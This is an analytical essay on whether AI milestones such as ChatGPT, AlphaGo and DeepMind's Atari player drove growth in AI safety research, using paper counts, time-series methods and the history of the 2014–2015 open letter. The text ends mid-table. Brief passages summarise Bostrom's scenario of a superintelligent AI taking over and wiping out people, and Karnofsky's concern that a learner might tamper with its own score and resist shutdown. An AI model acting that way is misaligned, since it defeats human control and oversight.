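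A count of safety papers also rises when conferences accept more papers of every kind, just as a count of malaria cases can rise when the population grows. *Assessment of effectiveness of DAMaN*, a plan for evaluating a malaria program in the Indian state of Odisha, includes the logarithm of the population as an offset, or fixed term, so that the model tracks cases per person. A model of AI safety papers can use the total number of accepted papers in place of the population. The DAMaN plan also allows for a lag by placing the break in 2018, a year after the program began.

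The steps c and d measure the effect of ChatGPT only if the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Nobody can observe whether it would have, but a steady growth rate over many earlier years makes this more believable, so researchers examine the pre-trend first. It must also be true that nothing else affecting the count, including the counting method, changed at the same moment, that people did not respond before the event, and that the field did not help to cause it.

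A good year for a subject tends to follow another good year. The model in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* allows for this by carrying a fraction of each period's error into the next. Without such a correction, researchers usually overstate how certain their results are.

Estimating the slopes before and after an event requires at least two measurements on each side of it, according to *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses during school closures. Each additional event adds two coefficients to estimate. Yearly counts therefore cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which was released three and a half months later.

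### ChatGPT and the conference papers

The three-conference count contained 26 safety papers in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 48 in 2022, which is growth of 36% a year. At that rate, there would be about 65 papers in 2023, 89 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. Measuring growth from 2019, when there were 9 papers, raises the rate to 75% a year and the predictions to about 84, 147 and 256. A third prediction extends the growth in the safety share of accepted papers, which was 16% a year from 2020 to 2022, and multiplies the predicted share by the number of papers the conferences actually accepted.

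| Prediction | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 36% a year (from 2020–2022) | 65 | 89 | 120 |
| Growth of 75% a year (from 2019–2022) | 84 | 147 | 256 |
| Safety share growing by 16% a year | 74 | 116 | 186 |
| Actual count | 101 | 370 | 744 |

The actual count beat all three predictions every year, and the gap widened. In 2025 it was between three and six times the prediction.

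Fitting the full model to the years 2020 to 2025, with 2023 as the first year after the event, gives b = 0.31, c = 0.58 and d = 0.69. Under this fit, the count grew by 36% a year before 2023, was about 79% above that trend in 2023, and grew by 171% a year from then on. The model has four coefficients and was fitted to only six numbers, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

The predictions are fragile because the early counts are small. If the classifier had found 12 safety papers in 2019 instead of 9, the growth rate would fall from 75% to 59% and the prediction for 2025 from 256 to 192. If papers on a subject appear independently, a count of 26 can also easily be off by five in either direction by chance. Allowing for this error in the 2020 and 2022 counts, the growth rate could be between about 7% and 72% a year. Even 72% would give only about 245 papers in 2025, a third of the actual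 number.

ETO's much broader count rose by about 33% a year from 2017 to 2022, which gives some support to the lower growth rate of 36%. But the two counts cover mostly different papers, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

A more serious problem is that growth may already have been speeding up before ChatGPT. The conference count rose by 19% in 2021 and 55% in 2022. A curve in which growth keeps accelerating at that pace fits the counts from 2020 to 2022 exactly and predicts 97, 252 and 855 papers for 2023 to 2025. Those predictions are fairly close to the actual counts, even though the curve assumes no effect from ChatGPT. The curve is not a credible forecast, because it also implies 28 papers in 2019, three times the actual number. Still, three yearly counts are too few to tell steady growth from accelerating growth.

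### Which papers could have responded

Submission deadlines narrow down which papers ChatGPT could have influenced. ICLR (2022) closed submissions for its 2023 conference nine weeks before ChatGPT's release. ICML closed submissions eight weeks after the release, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* set a deadline in May. The next ICLR deadline was in late September (ICLR 2023). Silva's collection includes the number of papers each conference accepted.

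| Conference | Submission deadline | Time from ChatGPT's release | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | 9 weeks before | 1,573 |
| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | 8 weeks after | 1,828 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 24 weeks after | 3,218 |
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | 43 weeks after | 2,260 |

None of the ICLR 2023 papers, 24% of the year's total, could have been a response to ChatGPT. Authors revise papers during review, but they can't easily turn one into a different study. ICLR's rules for 2024, for example, allowed reviewers to ignore changes far beyond a paper's original scope.

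Researchers submitting to ICML, who wrote 28% of the papers, had eight weeks, including the winter holidays. The organizers had time to ban text written by ChatGPT, except as part of an experiment, but eight weeks was hardly enough for a new research project. Only researchers submitting to NeurIPS, who wrote the remaining 49% and had five and a half months, had a realistic chance to start a project in response.

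The deadlines make the excess in 2023 harder to credit to ChatGPT. Over the whole period, the safety share was similar at the three conferences. If it was also similar in 2023, ICLR accepted about 24 safety papers that year, compared with about 15 at the previous year's average share. The extra papers would have been finished before ChatGPT came out. Counts for each conference and year would show whether ICLR did accept that many.

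The jump from 101 to 370 papers in 2024 is much better evidence, because all of that year's submissions came after the release. A researcher who started a project in spring 2023 could submit it to ICLR that September and appear in the 2024 count, which fits the expected lag of one or two submission cycles.

One solution is to treat 2023 as a transition year and leave it out. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025), a study of preprint abstracts, similarly dropped only December 2022 and still had 36 quarters before ChatGPT and four after. Without 2023, the conference count has only two years after ChatGPT, 2024 and 2025, which is the minimum for estimating a slope.

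Preprints have no submission deadlines, so any response should appear in them sooner than in conference papers. Safety papers on arXiv increased by 22% in 2022. At that rate, there would have been about 519 in 2023, 632 in 2024 and 769 in 2025, but there were 890, 2,191 and 3,813. The excess in 2023 was 71%, compared with 55% at the conferences, as expected if preprints come first. However, this baseline is a single year's growth, which may not have been typical.

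### Placebo dates and comparison groups

A placebo date is a date on which nothing relevant happened. If the method also shows a large effect on that date, its result for the real event is weaker evidence of a response.

The conference data do badly on this test. If someone had looked for an event at the start of 2021, the previous year's rise from 9 papers to 26 would have led them to expect 75 papers in 2021 and 217 in 2022. The actual counts were 31 and 48, which looks like a collapse. GPT-3 had come out in 2020, but a new language model is unlikely to have cut safety research by more than half. Moving the date to the start of 2022 gives a prediction of 37 papers, and the actual count was 30% higher. The 55% excess in 2023 is unremarkable by comparison. The 2024 count, about four times the prediction, is harder to dismiss.

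Clean placebo dates are also scarce because the milestones since 2012 came so close together that their effects can overlap.

A comparison group helps with some of these problems. Ideally it shares all the ordinary influences on the count but not the event. *Comparison of Citations Trends between the COVID-19 Pandemic and SARS-CoV, MERS-CoV, Ebola* (2020) compared new papers on COVID-19 with new papers on HIV, an established subject that a general change in medical publishing would also have affected. There were 8% as many COVID-19 papers as HIV papers in January 2020 and 13 times as many in May.

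AI ethics is a natural comparison for AI safety because researchers in both fields publish at the same conferences. In Silva's data, the number of ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. If the number of safety papers had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 130 in 2025 instead of 1,282.

But ethics is an imperfect comparison group because ChatGPT gave ethics researchers new questions too. That would make the difference between the fields understate safety's response. The difference could also overstate it if safety drew people out of ethics. At the machine-learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% by 2025, while the share of safety papers rose to 6.4%.

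Such movement is less likely the more separate the two groups are. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author ties linked people within the same camp. But they classed 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both fields. Moving from one subject to the other would not have been a large change for them.

General machine learning is the other possible comparison. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that papers on two long-standing topics, reinforcement learning and graph neural networks, grew smoothly through these years, while papers on large language models went from almost none to the largest single topic within three years. AI safety clearly broke from its trend after ChatGPT when compared with reinforcement learning, but its growth may have been part of a larger surge when compared with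 language models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second tests whether safety attracted researchers for its own sake.

Riccaboni and Verginer avoided the need for a perfect comparison group. They scored about 19,000 life-science research topics by how closely each was related to COVID-19, and checked whether the more closely related topics gained more. A similar comparison is possible within AI safety, since only some topics require a chatbot to study.

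In 2020, about 6 of Silva's 34 safety papers were on agent foundations, and about 6 others were on attacking, defending, constraining or testing models. By 2025, there were about 8 papers on agent foundations and about 770 in the other group. We would expect this pattern if usable language models drove the growth. However, some of it comes from Silva's definition, which ties work on resisting attacks to language models and agents. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the other models researchers could use by then.

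### Other events, insiders and feedback

ChatGPT's release was one of several events in the same half-year that could have changed the number of safety papers. FTX had just collapsed, and GPT-4, the pause letter and the first British government funding all followed by April 2023. In February, Meta released LLaMA, a language model that researchers could run and examine on their own computers. That may have mattered more than ChatGPT to researchers studying how models work internally, since they could use ChatGPT only through a website.

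Finer data can sometimes separate the effects of such events. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) studied how LLaMA's release affected the contributions of researchers working on language models. To exclude the effect of GPT-4, it used daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to the day before GPT-4's. The effect was smaller than in the main analysis but still statistically significant. Daily estimates also showed no significant increase after GPT-4. The study also checked conference deadlines, in case researchers were rushing to meet one. None of these checks can be done with yearly counts of safety papers or with founding years.

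The model assumes that nobody responds before the event, but laboratory staff and people who followed test scores had reason to expect something like ChatGPT before the public saw it. If they changed jobs or started projects in 2021 and 2022 as a result, the pre-trend includes their response, so the predictions for 2023 onwards would be too high and the estimated effect of ChatGPT too small. This bias could be large for foundings, which surged before the release, but may be small for conference papers, most of which came from researchers outside the field's own organizations.

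The AI safety field may also have helped to cause the milestones, for instance through Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Riccaboni and Verginer could reasonably treat COVID-19 as an external shock because the virus reached scientists from outside. An event study of ChatGPT makes the same assumption about its release, and would credit the release with growth that the early field may have partly caused.

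## What happened in 2014–2015: Superintelligence, the open letter and DeepMind

Prominent AI researchers first backed AI safety in large numbers in 2014 and 2015. The paper counts that were used to look for an effect of ChatGPT start after those years, so the evidence for this period consists of dated events and what the people involved said about them. In chronological order, the events look like a response to progress in AI.

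| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2013 | DeepMind posts its paper on a program that learned to play Atari games. |
| 24–26 January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and reportedly agrees to an ethics board. |
| April–1 May 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek publish a warning about superintelligent machines. |
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out. |
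| 2–5 January 2015 | About 80 people meet in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Elon Musk pledges $10 million at the end. |
| 11 January 2015 | Over 70 researchers call for work on keeping AI beneficial, in an open letter. |
| 1 July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute awards $7 million of grants to 37 teams. |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI. |

But the order of these events can't show that one led to the next. Some took years to prepare, and many of the same people took part in several.

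### DeepMind's Atari program and its sale

Mnih and colleagues said that deep learning's recent successes in computer vision and speech recognition had led them to try it on a program that learns by trial and error. The Atari player therefore came out of the advance that AlexNet had made famous. Many people in AI saw the program's importance at once, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom.

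Google bought the company five weeks later. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014 and that three new directors took over that day. Google confirmed the purchase two days later, as Hustad reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The price was reportedly half a billion dollars. Companies seldom agree on such a sum in five weeks, especially over Christmas, and the headline of Efrati (2014), *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, indicates that there was a rival bidder. Google and Facebook had therefore probably both taken an interest in DeepMind before its Atari work was public.

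DeepMind required that Google never use its work for espionage or defense, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to achieving AI, according to Khatchadourian. The founders evidently cared enough about the dangers to bargain over them. Their concern was probably not a reaction to the Atari result, since Tallinn and another investor had already been urging the company to think about safety.

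The board is poor evidence that the field grew, because outsiders can't tell whether it employed anyone or produced any research. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly, but DeepMind refused to say who was on it or what it discussed. In January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, Hassabis said the company had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential.

### A warning timed to a film

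An op-ed by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) was the first warning about advanced AI from scientists of Hawking's fame to reach a large newspaper audience. The Independent published it on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. It was timed to the release of the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. By 22 April a blogger had reposted an earlier version, Hawking's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), which opened by noting that the film was coming out that weekend.

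Hawking and colleagues did argue from progress in AI. They wrote that research was "progressing rapidly", citing self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They mentioned neither the ImageNet contest nor the Atari program, which few newspaper readers would have known. For the long-term danger, they used I. J. Good's 1965 argument.

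The op-ed also came out of existing organizations. Three of its four authors sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge center that Tallinn had helped to start, according to the university's announcement of the op-ed (Moss, 2014). The four complained that little serious research was under way outside non-profit institutes, and named CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Russell had also spoken about the subject at an AI conference in 2013, some months before the Atari paper.

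Some of the attention the op-ed attracted was for autonomous weapons rather than AI safety in the narrow sense. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against these weapons, recommended the op-ed to its supporters largely because of a sentence on a treaty to ban them.

### When Bostrom began *Superintelligence*, and what he argued

When the AAAI panel met at Asilomar in early 2009, more than three years before AlexNet, Bostrom was already working on a long book about threats to human survival, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology among others. Khatchadourian reports that the chapter on AI kept growing while the other subjects came to seem less pressing, and that Bostrom eventually pasted it into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. He had written his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s.

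In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could end up deciding the future of life on Earth. GiveWell quotes the three parts of his argument at length. First, such a machine might gain so large a lead that nobody could stop it. Second, its final goal could be almost anything, because a machine can be intelligent without having human values, and a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is easier to build in than human welfare. Third, as Omohundro had argued in 2008, nearly any goal would give the machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Because people are made of useful resources and might be a threat, the machine could wipe them out without malice.

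In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into computing hardware. He thought a slow rise from human-level AI to superintelligence was possible but less likely than a fast or medium-paced one.

Bostrom also made an argument about timing in the book, which opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a protector. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom worried that learning to control a superintelligent machine might take longer than building one. If so, people need to start the research before the danger is visible, which is the main reason for building the field in advance.

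Deep learning had little to do with any of this. According to a summary by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that worked through the book, Bostrom's first chapter listed existing uses of AI such as hearing aids, route-finders, face recognition and machine translation. It gave identifying objects as an example of a task that is easy for people but had proved hard for machines. That would be a strange example if AlexNet, which came out nearly two years earlier, had prompted the book. The Atari paper came out about half a year before the book, probably too late to change more than a detail.

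Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped to revive the fear of superintelligent machines. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he had never been keen on science fiction. Wilks's argument may apply better to the readers of *Superintelligence*, since Hawking and colleagues had used a film to introduce the same subject.

Progress in AI is harder to separate from the book's success than from its origins. The book became a New York Times best-seller, and Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Khatchadourian suggested that it drew a strong reaction "perhaps" because AI had recently made striking advances. He offered no evidence, but a philosopher's dense book on the same subject would plausibly have found fewer readers in 2009.

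### Why AI researchers came to Puerto Rico and signed

The organizers admitted no journalists to the conference, and participants needed permission to share what others said. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, law, when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

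DeepMind had a large part in the conference. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were three of the eleven members of its scientific organizing committee, and a fourth, Peter Norvig, was director of research at Google, DeepMind's owner. In the talk that the Future of Life Institute published, Tallinn called DeepMind "instrumental" in organizing the conference and gave this as evidence that his efforts to interest the company in safety had worked. He was an investor who had joined DeepMind's board to raise the subject, so he had an obvious reason to think so. Still, the founders' involvement carried more weight in January 2015 than it would have two years earlier, because of the Atari result and the sale to Google.

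The best evidence that advances in AI changed researchers' minds comes from comparing Puerto Rico with the AAAI panel six years earlier. Selman and Eric Horvitz chaired the panel and also sat on the Puerto Rico committee. Selman remembered the attitude at Asilomar as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In Puerto Rico, much the same questions led to a call for research. Khatchadourian explained the change by deep learning, which had made rapid progress between the two meetings, and he interviewed researchers who supported this explanation:

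- Russell said that pretty much all his contemporaries had seen progress they did not expect. His example was a video of a four-legged robot that keeps its balance when someone kicks it.
- Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who spoke in Puerto Rico, said he no longer had the feeling he'd had twenty-five years earlier that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge. He pointed to computer vision, which had turned out not to need a million special tricks.
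- In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty years before machines could describe the content of an image. Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs a month later. Poggio, who also went to Puerto Rico, dismissed the captions as automatic associations without understanding.

None of them said that they came to the conference or signed the letter because of a particular result. Their examples differ, and none mentioned Atari. If researchers changed their minds because of advances in AI, they were responding to several years of progress in many areas. An event study with its break at the Atari paper would therefore test for a jump at the wrong time.

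The reason given in the letter is also general, that "the progress in AI research makes it timely" to work on the benefits of AI as well as its abilities. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces the text and reports who signed first, lists successes in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering. The letter also credits earlier efforts, including the AAAI panel.

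Etzioni, one of the skeptics, told Khatchadourian that much of his disagreement with Bostrom came down to the time scale people had in mind. If that was true of other researchers, each unexpected advance in AI should have moved some of them closer to Bostrom's view, even if his arguments stayed the same.

The comparison with the AAAI panel has weaknesses, because the two meetings differed in more than date. AAAI had asked a panel of people from within the profession to assess the concerns. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and CSER paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, which was meant to identify promising research. The hosts chose the guests and had good reason to invite people who might agree with them.

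Some guests may have signed the open letter before they arrived. In *2015*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end. But Tallinn, in the text of a speech scheduled for the evening before the last day, thanked the audience for a letter that many of them had already signed. He seems to have written this before the new year, since he described an essay from July 2014 as published "earlier this year". If so, people were signing the letter before anyone reached Puerto Rico, and the conference persuaded fewer people than Conn's account suggests.

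It is also unclear what the signatories meant by signing. The letter called for AI that is "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction or superintelligence, though an attached list of research priorities did cover the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, signed, but later in 2015 he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought losing control of AI was a problem worth researching now. It judged that it would be no more reassuring if experts had signed without thinking much about the question.

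### How much money and work followed

The clearest growth of the period came from Musk's gift. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a little over $2 million a year between them. Musk and Open Philanthropy, which was then beginning to fund AI safety, paid for the first round of grants, worth $7 million. If the teams spent the money over three years, it added about $2.3 million a year, roughly as much as the two institutes had.

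The grants came six months after the pledge, about as fast as a funder can review proposals. Conn counted nearly 300 applications and GiveWell over 300. The applicants asked for almost $100 million in total, fourteen times what the first round paid out. The field had perhaps 50 technical staff at the time, so most of the applicants must have come from outside it.

The 300 can't all be counted as people won over by progress in AI, because researchers apply for money that is available. The call for proposals was also much broader than the concerns in *Superintelligence*. Besides computer science, it covered liability for autonomous systems, privacy, the ethics of self-driving cars and labor-market forecasts, so a lawyer already studying driverless cars could have applied without changing subject.

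The 37 teams received an average of about $189,000 each. Khatchadourian reported that the Future of Humanity Institute was about to receive $1.5 million from Musk for a new policy unit. If that sum came from the same round, as seems likely, over a fifth of the money went to an organization founded in 2005, and the other 36 teams received an average of about $153,000 each. That might pay one graduate student or junior researcher for two or three years. Thirty-six more researchers would still have been a large increase for a field of 50 or fewer, but some of the grants must have paid people for work they would have done anyway.

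The number of organizations changed little at first. All four institutes in the op-ed existed by the spring of 2014, before either the book or the letter. The five technical organizations dated to 2016 in the 2025 headcount include OpenAI, which was meant to build AI as well as make it safe. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, are in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, as is Russell, who opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

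Delays of one to two years fit what is known about other founders in the field. But AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol by then, and its effect on the 2016 foundings is hard to separate from that of the conference. Russell, though, was already convinced of the dangers and had been speaking publicly about them since 2013.

No consistent count of safety papers covers the years before and after the letter. The reviews that date the growth to 2015 or 2016 can't separate the letter's effect from the general growth of AI research. The three-conference count found only 9 safety papers in 2019, four years after the letter. The grants may have led to papers in journals, in law or under other labels, but the letter had not made AI safety a sizable subject where machine-learning researchers publish.

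The lack of language models may partly explain this. In 2015 researchers could not question a chatbot or try to trick it into misbehaving, and GPT-2 was four years away. Deep learning did provide some more concrete problems. According to GiveWell, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested work on systems that learn people's values, know when they are likely to be wrong, explain their decisions or cope with unfamiliar situations.

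*Superintelligence* counts as work on AI safety as well as publicity for it. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he had wanted to draw more attention to the risk and make some progress on the problem. Brundage, reviewing the book, called it by far the best work on these issues, which until then had been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. But Khatchadourian described it as a rigorous treatment of existing ideas, and did not think Bostrom had meant it to be deeply original.

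In 2014 and 2015, therefore, it was mostly attention that grew. Thousands of people signed the open letter, *Superintelligence* became a best-seller and the press covered the subject around the world, but perhaps only a few dozen researchers were newly paid to work on it. The attention was still an important change for people like Bostrom, who told Khatchadourian about "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all". Even then, he worried that people would focus on privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, the problems most researchers were already working on.

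### Which explanation fits, and what would settle it

The evidence suggests that the people who produced the book, the conference and the letter took up AI safety before the milestones, and that the researchers who joined them did so in response to advances in AI. Bostrom, Tallinn and Yudkowsky had committed themselves before AlexNet, and would probably have kept writing and organizing if deep learning had stalled. Hinton and the heads of Google's and Facebook's AI research probably would not have signed such a letter in 2009. Steady growth fits the evidence worst, because one man's pledge roughly doubled the field's funding in a year.

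That pledge is also the weakest point of the response explanation. Musk had praised *Superintelligence* and was an adviser to CSER by January 2015, so he may have donated because of the arguments, because of the progress he saw in AI companies, or both. Without him, the same letter would have led to far less funded research.

Several documents would help with what remains uncertain:

- **The dated list of signatures and the invitations to Puerto Rico.** These would show who signed before the conference and who declined to come, and so how far the organizers had selected people who already agreed.
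- **Drafts of *Superintelligence*.** They would show what Bostrom changed after AlexNet and after the Atari paper. The 2014 edition is the one to check for mentions of deep learning, since the 2016 paperback could include later additions.
- **The grant applications.** Comparing the 300 proposals with the applicants' earlier publications would show how many were changing subject.
- **GiveWell's interviews with Mitchell, Russell and the AAAI's Tom Dietterich.** GiveWell spoke to all three between February and April 2014, after the sale of DeepMind but before the book and the conference. Their answers are a better guide to what they thought then than interviews they gave in 2015, when they knew how the conference had turned out.

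## Milestones that produced little visible growth

The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter seem to have responded to several years of progress in AI rather than to one result. If most people come to AI safety that way, a single milestone should have little visible effect on the number of organizations, researchers or grants.

For each of six milestones, the table gives the number of organizations founded in the two calendar years before and the two calendar years after, based on the founding years in the 2025 headcount. It omits the year of the milestone itself because founders need time to react. Four of the milestones are in the list of ten near the start. The others are Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that in November 2020 predicted the shapes of proteins with close to laboratory accuracy.

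| Milestone | Technical, two years before | Technical, two years after | Non-technical, two years before | Non-technical, two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson (2011) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2 | 23 | 7 | 6 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 2 | 23 | 7 | 6 |

The number of technical organizations founded jumps only in the last three rows, and all three jumps reflect the same wave of foundings in 2021 and 2022. The counts in the early rows are probably too low, because the list tends to omit groups that have closed.

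### Watson and AlexNet

Watson's win had almost no visible effect on AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* has no entry for it, or for the 1997 match in which another IBM machine, Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Two groups that opened in 2011, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Oxford program on future technology, worked on AI risk as part of a wider subject. GiveWell staff also talked to the Singularity Institute that February. GiveWell said it was interested in the institute partly because its own audience was.

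Experts and the public rated Watson differently. Hawking and colleagues cited it in a 2014 newspaper article to show how fast AI was moving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky listed the advances that had most impressed AI researchers. He deliberately left out Watson and self-driving cars as examples that might seem significant to people outside the field.

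AlexNet impressed the experts, but AI safety groups did not quickly change course. In April 2013, six months later, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. Its research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), nearly all AI safety work in 2014 still took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million on it. Several institutes opened in 2013 and 2014, but at least the Cambridge center came out of conversations that started before AlexNet.

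AI research also took time to react to deep learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that citations to AI papers began to accelerate after 2013 and grew most strongly after 2015. If AI researchers needed one to three years to build on it, a response from AI safety within two years would have been surprisingly fast.

AlexNet later became a reason to fund AI safety. Karnofsky wrote that the 2012 result improved on the previous year's by 9.4 percentage points, when a gain of about 3 was typical. He gave similar figures for speech recognition and noted that researchers were applying deep learning to more and more kinds of task. He thought that with one to three more breakthroughs of the same generality, AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. His post came out three and a half years after AlexNet, well outside a two-year window.

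### AlphaGo and the work already under way

AlphaGo had a mass audience, and the headcount gives five technical organizations a founding year of 2016, but those dates are weak evidence that AlphaGo prompted new organizations. OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, nearly seven weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo's first win over a professional. Karnofsky described Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group is another of the five, as a relatively junior researcher in May 2016, so the year probably marks the start of his own work on safety rather than the opening of a group. The same is probably true of the entries for David Krueger's group and Owain Evans's organization, Truthful AI.

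The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in August 2016, five months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. The match may not have prompted it. Stuart Russell, the center's head, had been warning about advanced AI since 2013, and a university center with a grant of that size can easily take five months or more to arrange.

Open Philanthropy's own commitment is more plausibly a response to the match, since Karnofsky announced on 6 May 2016, seven weeks afterward, that AI risk would be a major priority that year. But he had been looking into the subject for about a year, and in August 2015 Open Philanthropy had given $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's grant program. Three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, were already advising him in detail.

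Karnofsky listed the match among four kinds of recent progress, but called it "debatable" whether the result should count as surprising, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used. On the blog of Open Philanthropy, then still a project of GiveWell, he also explained why his view of the cause had changed. He had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on a technology so far off. He became less doubtful because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and because further conversations had convinced him that some technical problems were worth working on at once. The only DeepMind system he used to illustrate such a problem was the Atari player. He wrote that a more capable learner of that kind might tamper with its own score and resist being switched off.

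*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June, fourteen weeks after the match. Its six authors included all three of Karnofsky's advisers, and two of them, Amodei and Steinhardt, had suggested similar problems to Open Philanthropy in 2015, so the paper could have come out in the summer of 2016 even if AlphaGo had lost.

Some people did cite AlphaGo as a reason to care about AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Atari player and its savings on data-center cooling as evidence that one company's methods were working in many domains without a new design each time. But the center was founded in 2013, as the Foundational Research Institute, so the match gave it a better example for a case it was already making.

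AI safety spending did not speed up noticeably after AlphaGo's match in 2016. AI Impacts estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Spending therefore nearly doubled in 2015, doubled in 2016, and was expected to grow by about 60% in 2017.

Much of the 2016 increase came from money that donors had committed earlier. AI Impacts assumed that the teams funded by the Future of Life Institute spent 37% of their grants that year. If that share applies to the whole $7 million round, they spent about $2.6 million, most of the $3.3 million increase. AI Impacts did not count work on near-term policy, so the round probably contributed less than that.

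Companies accounted for most of the rest, and AlphaGo might have affected their spending. Industry spending on safety rose from about $0.7 million in 2015 to $1.6 million in 2016. By the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. But several had moved from nonprofits or universities, where they already did this work for much less money. AI Impacts assumed that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, so a few such moves could raise industry spending sharply without adding anyone to the field.

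AlphaGo could also have prompted a response that these sources don't cover. Its audience was largest in East Asia, but the headcount omits many Chinese groups and the Research Almanac omits articles published only in Chinese.

### GPT-2 and the 2020 papers

No technical safety organization in the headcount was founded in 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, and only three were founded in 2020. The headcount includes three non-technical organizations founded in 2019, one of which is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founding grant was probably being prepared before GPT-2's release.

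Safety papers at the three main conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 26 in 2020. The timing is consistent with a response to GPT-2, announced in February 2019, because a paper begun after the announcement could have been submitted that autumn and counted in 2020. But a handful of labs could account for the 17 extra papers.

Riedel and Deibel's count, by contrast, showed a fall in technical safety research from 2019 to 2020, but not in work on forecasting, governance and strategy. It covered about 360 papers and reports produced by 17 safety-focused organizations from 2016 to 2020. The fall affected the largest contributors, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Berkeley center. Riedel and Deibel said they did not understand why, but suggested the pandemic, missing papers or a shift to other formats such as blog posts as possible causes. They warned that the 2020 numbers were less reliable than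 earlier ones.

Both counts could be right, since Riedel and Deibel included only research from safety organizations, while the conference count includes everyone. If so, interest was growing outside the field's own institutions while their output dipped, but the numbers are too small to be confident of this. The organizations also kept some of their work secret. MIRI announced at the end of 2018 that it would not publish most of its research by default, and Juric and colleagues suggested that such decisions may be one reason there were few papers on some long-term topics.

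GPT-2's clearest effect on AI safety was a debate about disclosure norms, which began after OpenAI at first held back the full model. *Timeline of AI safety* records this debate, but it was among people already in the field and did not increase their number.

### GPT-3, where the measures disagree

GPT-3 is the hardest case to judge, because some counts hardly moved after it and others multiplied.

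| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
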